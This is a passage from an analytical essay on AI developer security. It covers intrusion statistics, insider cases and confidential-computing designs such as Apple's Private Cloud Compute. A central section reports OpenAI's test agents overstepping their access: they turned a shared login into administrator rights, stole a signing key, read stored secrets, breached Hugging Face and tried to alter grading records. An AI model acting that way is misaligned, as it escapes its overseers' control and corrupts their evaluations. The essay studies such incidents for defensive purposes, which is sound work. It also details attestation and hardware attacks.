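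Payments to researchers also change how many flaws they report. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, and told The Hacker News that the award covered the flaw on its own side, not the actions against Discourse. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that average payments for flaws of medium severity or worse more than quadrupled, and that an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the API could now earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports a more than fourfold increase for critical flaws. If researchers report twice as many flaws in 2027, the cause may be higher rewards or AI making flaws easier to find, and OpenAI's systems could still have become safer.

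The absence of known thefts can also mislead. Suppose five developers each go four years without detecting a theft of weights, a total of 20 developer-years. Even if they would have noticed every theft, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/20, or 0.15 thefts per developer per year. If they would have noticed only a third of thefts, the limit rises to 0.45, or nearly one theft every two years for each developer.

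### What companies would have to disclose

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a single incident in detail. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, and worked with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which prepared their own report on how the agents behaved. Such reports help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but even a hundred of them would not show how often serious incidents happen, because nobody would know how many went unreported.

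Estimating how often outsiders gain access requires shorter, more regular reports, which companies would file even in years without incidents. Each report would list the intrusions and accidental exposures known to the company, including how each one happened, what tool or information was involved, how long the access lasted, and whether the company or an outsider discovered it. Companies would also have to report how many people held each kind of access. If a company with 500 holders had three stolen logins in a year, the annual rate would be 0.6% per holder. A rate measured this way could replace the invented 0.5% used earlier.

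One company's figures would be very imprecise. If it had only three thefts, and they were independent, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.8%. If ten similar companies reported 30 thefts among 5,000 holders, the range would narrow to about 0.4% to 0.9%. The real uncertainty would be larger if several thefts came from a shared flaw, such as an infected package, so the reports would need to identify thefts with a common cause.

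Companies would also have to measure how many intrusions they miss. One way is to hire testers to break in without warning the security team. If the team notices 30 of 40 test intrusions, it detects about 75% of them. If it also notices six real intrusions that year, the best estimate of the true number is eight. Publishing the tests in which the testers failed to get in would also show how many attempts there are for each success.

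Another way to estimate the total number of intrusions is to search the same records twice. Suppose a company's monitoring finds eight intrusions, and an independent team later reviews the logs and finds six, including four of those eight. The team found half of the intrusions already known. If it also found about half of all intrusions, there were about 12, and both searches missed about two. Anthropic's review of its old test records was this kind of second search, although it looked for break-ins by Anthropic's own models, not break-ins at Anthropic.

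Companies have good reasons not to publish all of this. Describing how recent intruders got in would help attackers, and a company that reported its intrusions honestly would look worse than one that never checked for them. Companies could instead send the details in confidence to a government agency or an industry body, which would publish combined figures after a delay. They would then have less reason to worry that looking harder for intrusions, and so finding more, would make them look worse than others.

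Even good estimates would be least reliable for the strongest attackers. Both methods assume that real intruders are about as easy to find as the ones already found, but a skilled intelligence service would try hard to avoid the monitoring and leave nothing in the logs. The estimates could be fairly accurate for intrusions through stolen passwords and badly configured business software, but would probably be too low for intrusions by a state that wanted a copy of the weights.

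## Whether people and AI agents with legitimate access can be restrained

Counts of break-ins leave out misuse by insiders, who already have legitimate access and can do harm without stealing a password. An on-call engineer who reads ten conversations to diagnose a fault uses the same page and login as one who reads them to blackmail a politician. Insiders may also know which actions set off an alarm, who reviews the logs and which colleagues approve requests without reading them.

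It is hard to identify a dishonest employee by behaviour alone. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing documents. Each month, its monitoring software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging any honest employee. It will flag about 50 honest people a month, so the chance that a flagged employee is the thief is less than 2%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that chance to about 15%, but a thief who knows how the software works could avoid the behaviour it flags.

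### An engineer who copied files for a year

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in its supercomputing data centres. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. A later indictment put the number at more than 1,000 files, or about three a day if he spread them evenly. An engineer might open three files in an hour of ordinary work. The files went to one of Google's own services, which may have made the uploads look less suspicious. They would not have triggered a traffic cap meant to slow the theft of terabytes of weights.

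During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors say he told Google about neither. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also say he had an intern use his Google identity card while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office, which would have made the door records wrong.

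In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

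Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even if that is true, Google had lost control of the documents and could not stop him from using them later.

### A recorder and a search tool

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 over a hidden audio recorder, has pleaded not guilty. According to the summary of the complaint in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors allege that he hid the recorder behind a television in a conference room he had no permission to enter, probably around 28 September. OpenAI's staff found it two days later.

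The complaint also alleges that he used an internal productivity tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* describes the tool as an AI agent and reports that he used it for about a month, until 16 September.

Employees have good reasons to ask where a room is or whether a manager is in the building. An AI search tool can combine the answers from calendars, floor plans and travel documents. Without it, an employee would have to ask several colleagues, one of whom might wonder why. A developer can limit the tool to documents that the person asking could already open. That protects research files but does little to protect calendars that the whole company can read. The developer could also restrict some combinations, for example by letting anyone find a meeting room but not list every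 meeting an executive will hold there.

The searches left records that investigators could use later. But somebody found the recorder behind the television, and none of the published allegations suggests that the searches had raised an alarm.

After Alfozan's arrest, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements and the judge's decision to grant him bail before a trial due to start on 20 January.

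OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he could learn about sensitive research without that access, because executives discussed it aloud in that room.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of xAI's model Grok found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change.

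In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt on 14 May without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised a 24-hour monitoring team and stricter checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

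xAI thus opened the knowledge and guarded the power. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the safety of a system prompt should depend on who can change it, and users had already managed to read this one. Publication also lets outsiders object to a bad instruction that xAI's own reviewers have approved.

But publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the live system uses the same text, because someone who can edit the live prompt without review can leave the public copy unchanged. Publishing works much better if the servers accept only the reviewed and published file, so that employees have no other way to install a prompt. xAI already had a review process in May, but evidently someone could change the prompt without going through it.

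The public noticed both changes because they produced strange answers or instructions that users could read. An insider who made Grok's answers slightly more favorable to one company's products might go unnoticed for much longer.

### One login for many agents

OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over an internal server through a login the company had given them. The server stored software packages so that agents could install them without using the open internet. Many separate training and testing jobs used the same login, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

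The login was meant for fetching software, but it also let agents leave files on the server. In May, agents that lacked something for their tasks began to leave notes asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and answered, and they were soon using the server as a message board without needing to exploit a flaw.

On 26 June, agents in a test of hacking ability exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared login into administrator rights. About twenty minutes later, they had created two administrator accounts of their own. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents use the board and reach the internet without permission, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*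 reports.

Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake. OpenAI had told these agents to find and exploit weaknesses, so probing the network looked much like their assigned work. The agents kept control of the server until their heavy use crashed it late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised accounts, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents soon found other ways to get access. On 13 July they stole the key that the server used to sign administrator passes, which let them make new passes whenever they liked. On 19 July a different internal model, in a separate test, found a copy of this key among files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. Cancelling a stolen pass therefore does not keep out an intruder who has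 the signing key, unless the company also changes the key.

That day, agents also moved from the package server into OpenAI's cloud systems. They obtained credentials for the systems that store secrets, manage identities and build software, and read 956 stored secrets. These included the package server's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

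The company's timeline shows how little time the defenders had. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, the agents had the secrets by about 14:43, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. A stop switch that takes effect within 35 seconds would have made a great difference only if somebody had decided to use it within two and a half hours of the alert.

OpenAI's repairs address most of these failures. They are designed for leakage and treat the company's own agents as the attacker. Untrusted code must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. Two independent sets of controls limit the code's network connections, and a job should be unable to change its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that the code can still reach, and adding tripwires that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. OpenAI says it designed the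 network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service can't by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

The repair plan focuses on isolation and detection. It doesn't include giving every job its own identity, though that would help responders tell which job did what in the next incident.

### How agents differ from employees

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that governments should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as potential insider threats. They note that the usual definition of insider risk doesn't require bad intentions, because an insider can also do harm by mistake. But most government insider programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in conditions like those of its job, monitoring it continuously,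 and limiting the harm it could do if testing and monitoring fail. They add that a model that misbehaves in a contrived test may not misbehave in use.

They are right about this gap. But they go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because the differences affect which controls work.

Agents are far more numerous than employees and much faster. Ding copied files for nearly a year, whereas OpenAI's agents in July took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administering several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's package server. Agents also shared their discoveries through the message board, and copies of one model probably have the same weaknesses. Assuming that each insider's risk is independent is therefore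 much less realistic for agents than for employees.

Their motives differ too. Prosecutors said Ding wanted to build a business, while OpenAI's agents were trying to complete their tests. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can weaken this motive by removing tasks that can't be solved and by not rewarding agents for cheating. OpenAI accidentally rewarded cheating during training when it gave an agent full credit for copying a hidden answer.

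Punishment may deter people, though not reliably. NDTV Profit reports that the normal sentencing range for Ding was zero to six months. That is a modest risk compared with the chance to run an AI company, although he also lost his career at Google. Others leave before anyone can arrest them. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes two Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. A jury convicted one in 2022, but the other left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

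An agent has no career or freedom to lose, but its developer can change its behaviour directly, which an employer cannot do with staff. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But with thousands of agents running, some would still attack, and anyone who can edit the instructions can undo the improvement.

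Agents are harder to identify than employees if they share a login, but their reasoning is easier to inspect. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The models also tried to erase or alter records to deceive the software that graded them. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the records its graders or monitors relied on, which is a good reason to store such records where agents can't reach them.

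False alarms matter less with agents than with people. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the invented company with 5,000 employees applied this rule to its staff, it might suspend and humiliate 50 honest people every month. Pausing 50 honest agents would only waste some computing time and delay some research.

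Vetting has limits for both people and AI agents. A background check can't reveal a job offer that an employee will receive three years later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's tests had not found. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. Giving a new model few permissions at first is therefore sensible, as a company might do with a new employee.

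### Controls that work for both

The same four controls could have helped in several of these cases, though none would have been enough in all of them.

| Control | Ding's copying | The changes to Grok's prompt | OpenAI's package server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities | Ties the copying to one person, if nobody else uses his badge | Shows who made the change, but only afterwards | Shows which job misused the server, so that staff can cancel that job's access alone |
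| Narrow permissions | Puts fewer files within reach, though the job requires some | Lets very few people edit the live prompt | Lets agents fetch software but not leave files |
| Second approver | Little help with reading; more with uploads to private accounts | Probably the best protection, if nobody can bypass it | Too slow for every download, but practical for new administrator accounts |
| Compartments | Limits the theft to projects he worked on | Little effect | Gives each group of tests its own server, so that agents can't leave notes for other groups |

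An agent that has taken over a server can create accounts there without asking anyone, so a separate system has to enforce any approval requirement. The approver also needs to be independent of the agent. OpenAI's coding agent has a mode in which another model reviews actions that need extra permission, and in early experiments the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This approach is promising because a model can review more requests than people could read. But if both models have similar training, an argument that misleads one may mislead the other.

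Compartments limit how much one insider can take. Suppose 1,000 employees each work on two of a company's 20 projects, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing their access in a given year. If all the code is in one repository that everyone can read, the chance that at least one person with access to a particular project misuses it that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each project has its own repository, which only the 100 people working on it can read, the chance falls to about 10%. The company is just as likely to have a dishonest employee, but that person can take two projects instead of 20.

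OpenAI is somewhere between these, with its shared repository and separate ones for much of its most sensitive work. Restricting access to code also achieves little if everyone can open documents that describe the same methods. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on the code-storage service GitHub and the workplace chat system Slack. According to OpenAI and one of the newspaper's sources, the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

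An AI assistant can undo this separation. If it can read all 20 repositories and answers questions from anyone, the company in effect has one repository again. The assistant should work with the permissions of the person using it, and preferably with fewer. An agent correcting a settings file for the medicines classifier needs only that file and its tests, even if the engineer who started it can open much more.

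Strict compartments are easier to apply to agents than to people. A company can start a new agent with access to one project and end that access when the task is finished. Unlike an employee, the agent doesn't need to learn about other teams' work to advance its career or develop future ideas.

### What compartments cost research

The best argument against compartments is that people need to learn about other teams' work. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and encourages the creativity that leads to breakthroughs. Many of their researchers come from universities, where people discuss their methods freely. If one team spends a month on a training fault that another team solved last year, the company may never find out that the month was wasted. Managers can easily underestimate this loss because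 it is difficult to measure.

Suspicion can itself do harm, especially if it falls on people because of their nationality. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) quotes Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, as saying that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". He was defending his client, but this is also good security advice. Prosecutors proved that Ding stole trade secrets but could not show that he knew he was helping a foreign government or intended to. A control that detects unusual copying would apply to him and to an American who wanted to start a company in California. A company that watched only its foreign staff would miss the American and investigate many innocent people.

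Some researchers worry more about too much openness. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The newspaper's sources said some employees have become more worried about the open approach as AI has grown more capable.

Supporters of compartments reply that compartments can reduce suspicion. If only 100 of a company's 1,000 employees can open a project, the company has no reason to monitor the other 900 for misuse of it. A company can also leave most research open and close only a few valuable methods, as in the first two levels of the RAND scale for know-how. For example, it can tell everyone that a method made training 10% cheaper but keep the exact recipe within one team. Researchers with a good reason to see the recipe could get access within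 a day.

The objection is a strong one against closing most of a laboratory's research, but it is much weaker against the controls that would have helped most at xAI and OpenAI. Hardly any scientific discovery depends on letting an employee rewrite a public model's instructions alone, or on letting thousands of agents share a login.

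## Whether infrastructure can withstand its own administrators' tools

Most of the controls described so far run on machines whose administrators can usually switch the controls off. Apple tried to remove this weakness from the servers that handle the harder AI requests from its phones and computers. The system, Private Cloud Compute, was announced in 2024 and is meant to prevent even Apple staff with administrative access to the servers from reading a user's request.

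A server has to decrypt a request before a model can answer it, so Apple couldn't use the end-to-end encryption that protects a message between two phones. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how decrypted data can escape from an ordinary AI service without anyone meaning harm. An engineer who backs up a failing server during an outage may copy users' data, and a new release may start logging requests and no one outside the company could tell. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, distinguishes a promise about how a service will treat data from a technical limit on what the service can do with it, and Apple wanted the technical limit.

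### What Apple left out

An administrator of an ordinary server can open a remote shell, which lets her run commands on it from another machine, and attach a debugger, which can pause a program and read its memory. Apple left both tools out of its Private Cloud Compute servers, along with general-purpose logging. The servers can send out only log entries and measurements that Apple defined and reviewed in advance, so an engineer can't decide during an outage to record what users are typing.

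She can't install the missing tools either. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list of permitted code when the node starts, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running.

The node deletes a user's data after sending the reply. As a second precaution, the Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the data disk at every restart and doesn't keep the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

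Apple also wanted to stop an attacker who controls one node from steering a chosen person's requests to that node. The system that distributes requests can't identify who sent them, and each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of nodes. If each request were encrypted for a random 50 of 10,000 nodes, one compromised node could decrypt at most 0.5% of requests. If a politician sent 200 requests, there would still be a 63% chance that the node could decrypt at least one, but the attacker would not know who sent it unless the text revealed this.

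Someone with an operator's login could presumably still do some damage, such as taking nodes out of service. Apple's security guide also has a chapter on settings and downloadable files that change how a node behaves while it runs, according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas. The harm these could do depends on which settings Apple permits.

Apple's core requirements all concern users' data, not the secrecy of the model's weights. Apple does protect the model files against tampering, because an altered model could mislead users. A company mainly worried about stolen weights would need to add to this design.

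### One request, from the phone to the deleted key

Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed hardware report that lets a distant party check which software it is running. The user's phone does this check before it sends any data. Apple's description and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) give the sequence of steps.

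1. The phone proves to an identity service that it may use the system and receives a long-lived token.
2. It exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. It makes the exchange through a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but can't read the traffic.
3. The phone obtains a short list of available nodes, with an attestation for each. The report contains a measurement, which is a digital fingerprint of the software the node loaded.
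4. The phone checks the node's certificate, which Apple issued after inspecting the hardware, and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved releases. If either check fails, the phone sends that node nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the request with a fresh key and locks copies of that key so that only the approved nodes can open them. It sends the result through the relay with a one-time token attached.
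6. A gateway checks the one-time token. The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the answer.
7. The node deletes the request. It periodically discards the areas of memory that held users' data, and the disk key disappears at the next restart.

The tokens prove that a phone is entitled to the service without identifying it. They use blind signatures, in which the signer signs a number it can't see. With an RSA key that has public part e, private part d and modulus N, the phone hides a number m by multiplying it by rᵉ, where r is random. The service signs the product and returns (m·rᵉ)ᵈ, which equals mᵈ·r modulo N. The phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. If the service later sees m and its signature, it can't tell which phone it signed m for.

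Step 7 is the weakest in one respect, because no cryptographic protocol can force a machine to delete data it has read. Dittmar and colleagues point out that software has to do this. Attestation helps by identifying the software, so outsiders can examine the right program and check whether it deletes the data.

### What outsiders found

Apple publishes the compiled programs for every production release of Private Cloud Compute and offers researchers a simulated node that runs on a Mac. They can use it to start a release, change it and attach a debugger. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company pays rewards of up to $1 million, and one reward category covers attacks that begin with internal access.

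Dittmar and colleagues analysed the software on Macs and iPhones and altered the stored tokens to test how Apple's servers responded. The devices followed the published protocol, and the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as expected if the nodes store nothing. But the servers checked tokens less strictly than the documents suggest. They accepted the same one-time token between two and five times, and they accepted tokens taken from a different Mac, even when the long-lived token came from one machine and the one-time tokens from another. They also accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

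There was a weakness in the anonymity as well. Each one-time token contains a number that the phone calculates from its long-lived token and a random value called a salt:

number = SHA256(long-lived token, salt).

Anyone with the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation and work out which requests came from the same device. Only the node that processes the request receives all three, so an operator's stolen login shouldn't be enough to link requests.

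None of these faults let the researchers read anyone else's requests. The missing signature check is still troubling, because Apple's published source code includes the check but the live service apparently had it switched off. Source code is good evidence about a live service only if outsiders can compile it and get exactly the same program. Apple's builds aren't reproducible, and Apple publishes only part of the source, so researchers have to work from the compiled programs, which is slow.

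*PCC* (2024), an assessment the security company Trail of Bits published at launch, raised a related doubt about which machine-learning code Apple would open to inspection. Trail of Bits had already demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the model loads, so attestation needs to cover the model files as well as the program that runs them. Apple says its model files have the same integrity protection as its code.

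### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Apple locks down the whole machine. Most other designs use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts an area of memory and blocks other programs, including the machine's operating system, from reading it. An administrator can start and stop a protected virtual machine but isn't meant to be able to see inside it.

Google's Private AI Compute combines protected virtual machines with Google's own AI chips. Google says in its technical brief that its trusted machines run only attested software, that they attest to one another before exchanging users' data, and that administrators can't get into the running programs. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report (NCC Group, 2025). The review covered the overall design and the AI chips' platform.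 It did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based confidential computing platform, which provides much of the protection against administrators.

NCC Group also found a way the relay could reveal users' identities. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) describes it as a side channel, a leak through something incidental such as how long a task takes. Google rated the risk low because many people use the system at once and their traffic obscures the timing.

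Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for optional AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Its design has similar aims to Apple's and, like Google's, uses protected virtual machines. Anthropic's work is at an earlier stage. In June 2025, it published research on confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs, including how protected machines could guard weights as well as users' data.

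| System | What an administrator's login should still allow | What the design protects | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Taking nodes out of service; changing permitted settings | Users' requests; model files only against tampering | Independent study by Dittmar and colleagues; an outside audit of how Apple prepares the nodes |
| Google | Managing the machines, but not entering the running programs | Users' requests | NCC Group, without the AMD-based platform or the phone apps |
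| Meta | Managing the machines that host the protected programs | WhatsApp messages that users submit to AI features | Outside security reviews |
| Anthropic | Depends on the finished design | Users' data and weights | None of a working service, because the published work is research |

In June 2026 Apple began running part of Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel chips with protected memory. Google maintains the buildings and machines, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple didn't want to depend on protected memory alone, so the attestation also covers the firmware and the host system around it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so early users had less than the full protection. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026)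 adds that users must now trust more manufacturers, firmware and supply chains than when Apple made everything itself.

Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for comparing such systems the same month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that level 0 relies on company policy and level 1 on sealed, auditable machines. Level 2 adds public verification and anonymous requests, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple designed the scale and its own product does well on it, but the order of the levels is sensible, because sealing a machine does little against a dishonest operator if outsiders can't check what the operator sealed inside.

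### Whoever signs the software

A machine that runs only signed software will run anything that carries the right signature. An attacker who can't open a shell on Apple's nodes might try to get Apple to sign a release that includes a shell. Requiring signatures shifts power from thousands of administrators' logins to the signing key and the people who decide what to sign with it.

In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and US investigators linked it to China. Microsoft's systems normally issue a signed token after someone logs in, and its email servers accept the token as proof of identity. With the key, which Microsoft created in 2016, the hackers could make their own tokens without anyone's password. The key should have worked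 only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it work for business email too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published a report on the case in 2024.

A replaceable key protects its owner only if the owner replaces it, as Kerckhoffs warned. Microsoft had stopped changing these keys by hand in 2021, after a change caused a large outage, and had no automatic process for changing them. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory that engineers had moved to a debugging system. It later said it had found no dump containing the key, and the board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got it.

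Private Cloud Compute makes a stolen software-signing key harder to use in secret, because the thief would also have to add the malicious release to a public log.

These logs usually store the fingerprints of releases in a tree. The operator takes a fingerprint of each pair of neighbouring fingerprints and repeats this until one is left at the top. Changing any old entry changes the top fingerprint. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, so independent observers need to compare the top fingerprints they receive.

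A log deters misuse only if somebody inspects it. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for weeks before researchers could examine it, and they would then have to find the harmful part in compiled code.

Requiring several people to sign can stop a bad release earlier. Suppose five employees each hold part of the signing power, any three can approve a release, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing their part to an attacker in a year. The chance that the attacker collects at least three is

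10 × 0.005³ × 0.995² + 5 × 0.005⁴ × 0.995 + 0.005⁵,

or about one in 800,000. With a single key holder it would be one in 200. Three out of five is also practical. If each person is unavailable 10% of the time, the company can sign an urgent fix 99% of the time, whereas a rule that all five must sign would allow it only 59% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the signers can tell what they are signing. If all five receive the file from a build server that an attacker has infected, they may honestly approve the attacker's program. Each signer should therefore compile the source independently and compare fingerprints, which is another reason to want reproducible builds.

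### Attacks on protected memory

Three groups of researchers published attacks on protected memory in the autumn of 2025. Each attack required opening the machine to place a device between the processor and the memory.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing about $50 to redirect the processor's requests to the wrong part of memory. This defeated protections from Intel and AMD on machines with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic, with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail, by a team that included researchers from the same two universities, extended this attack to newer DDR5 memory for a similar price.

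Eavesdropping works because these products encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An eavesdropper who sees enough repetitions can work out a secret without breaking the cipher. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is accurate, but it is a problem for customers who bought the products to avoid having to trust the data centre's staff. The attack requires fitting a device inside a server. A technician in the building could do that, and so could an intelligence service that intercepts the server on its way there, but a thief with only an on-call engineer's password could not.

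An attacker could buy a server of the same type as the developer's, extract its attestation key at home and use it to impersonate one of the developer's machines without entering the data centre. The phone should therefore check that the machine belongs to the developer, as well as that the processor is genuine. Apple issues a certificate to each of its own nodes and keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. It also requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could expose users' data, so a key stolen from an Intel processor should not be enough on its own.

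Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for attackers with physical access to its own nodes. It photographs the nodes' components at high resolution during manufacture, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the machines again on arrival, with an outside observer present. Apple accepts that a very capable attacker might still break into a few nodes, and relies on distributing requests randomly to limit what the attacker would learn.

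Some attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, published StackWarp, an attack that let anyone who controlled the host computer, as an administrator does, interfere with a virtual machine protected by AMD. AMD released a fix, so attestation should also show whether a machine has the latest security updates, and phones should reject any machine that doesn't.

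The protection itself causes only a modest slowdown. Google Cloud claims "minimal performance impact" for its confidential graphics machines but gives no figure. Researchers at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper processors, and close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor. If speed fell by 7%, a company would need about 1,075 servers to do the work of 1,000, which is probably a smaller burden than losing convenient tools.

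### The on-call console, rebuilt

A developer that adopted these designs would have to change every function of the on-call engineer's console.

The log viewer would show only counts and error codes, because the servers would release nothing else. The system prompt and the classifier would become part of the signed release, and the console would let the engineer roll back to an earlier approved version but not write a new one. Fine-tuning would move to separate machines, whose output couldn't reach customers without a new release.

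The developer would store the weights only in encrypted form. A key service would check each machine's attestation and send the decryption key only if the machine was running approved serving software. The decrypted weights would stay in memory designed to be unreadable to the administrator, and the approved software would have no function for exporting them.

| Function | What a stolen login can no longer do | What now takes several people | What remains |
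|---|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | Open anyone's conversation | Signing a release that logs the text | Conversations that users choose to submit with a complaint |
| Edit the system prompt | Write new instructions for every customer | Signing a release with a new prompt | Return to an older prompt with a known weakness |
| Turn off a classifier | Let harmful answers through | Signing a release without the classifier | Return to an older classifier that misses more |
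| Start a fine-tuning job | Put an altered model in front of customers | Signing a release with the altered model | Use of the altered model on the training machines, if the login reaches them |
| Export the weights | Download a copy | Signing a release that sends the weights out | Copies on the training machines; attacks on the hardware or the key service |

One stolen login is no longer enough to cause the worst harms. The training machines are now the easiest target, because researchers need more freedom on them than a serving machine allows. If the training machines hold an unencrypted copy of the weights, a thief will go after that copy instead of the well-protected servers. *Sealed Computation* (2019), a paper on trustworthy cloud services, notes that sealing a machine guarantees nothing about what happened before it was sealed.

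The old versions in the last column are also a risk, because an attacker may want to restore one with a known security hole. Engineers still need to be able to undo a faulty update quickly, so the developer can keep a short list of versions that are safe to restore and remove any found to have a serious flaw.

### A bad change that everybody approved
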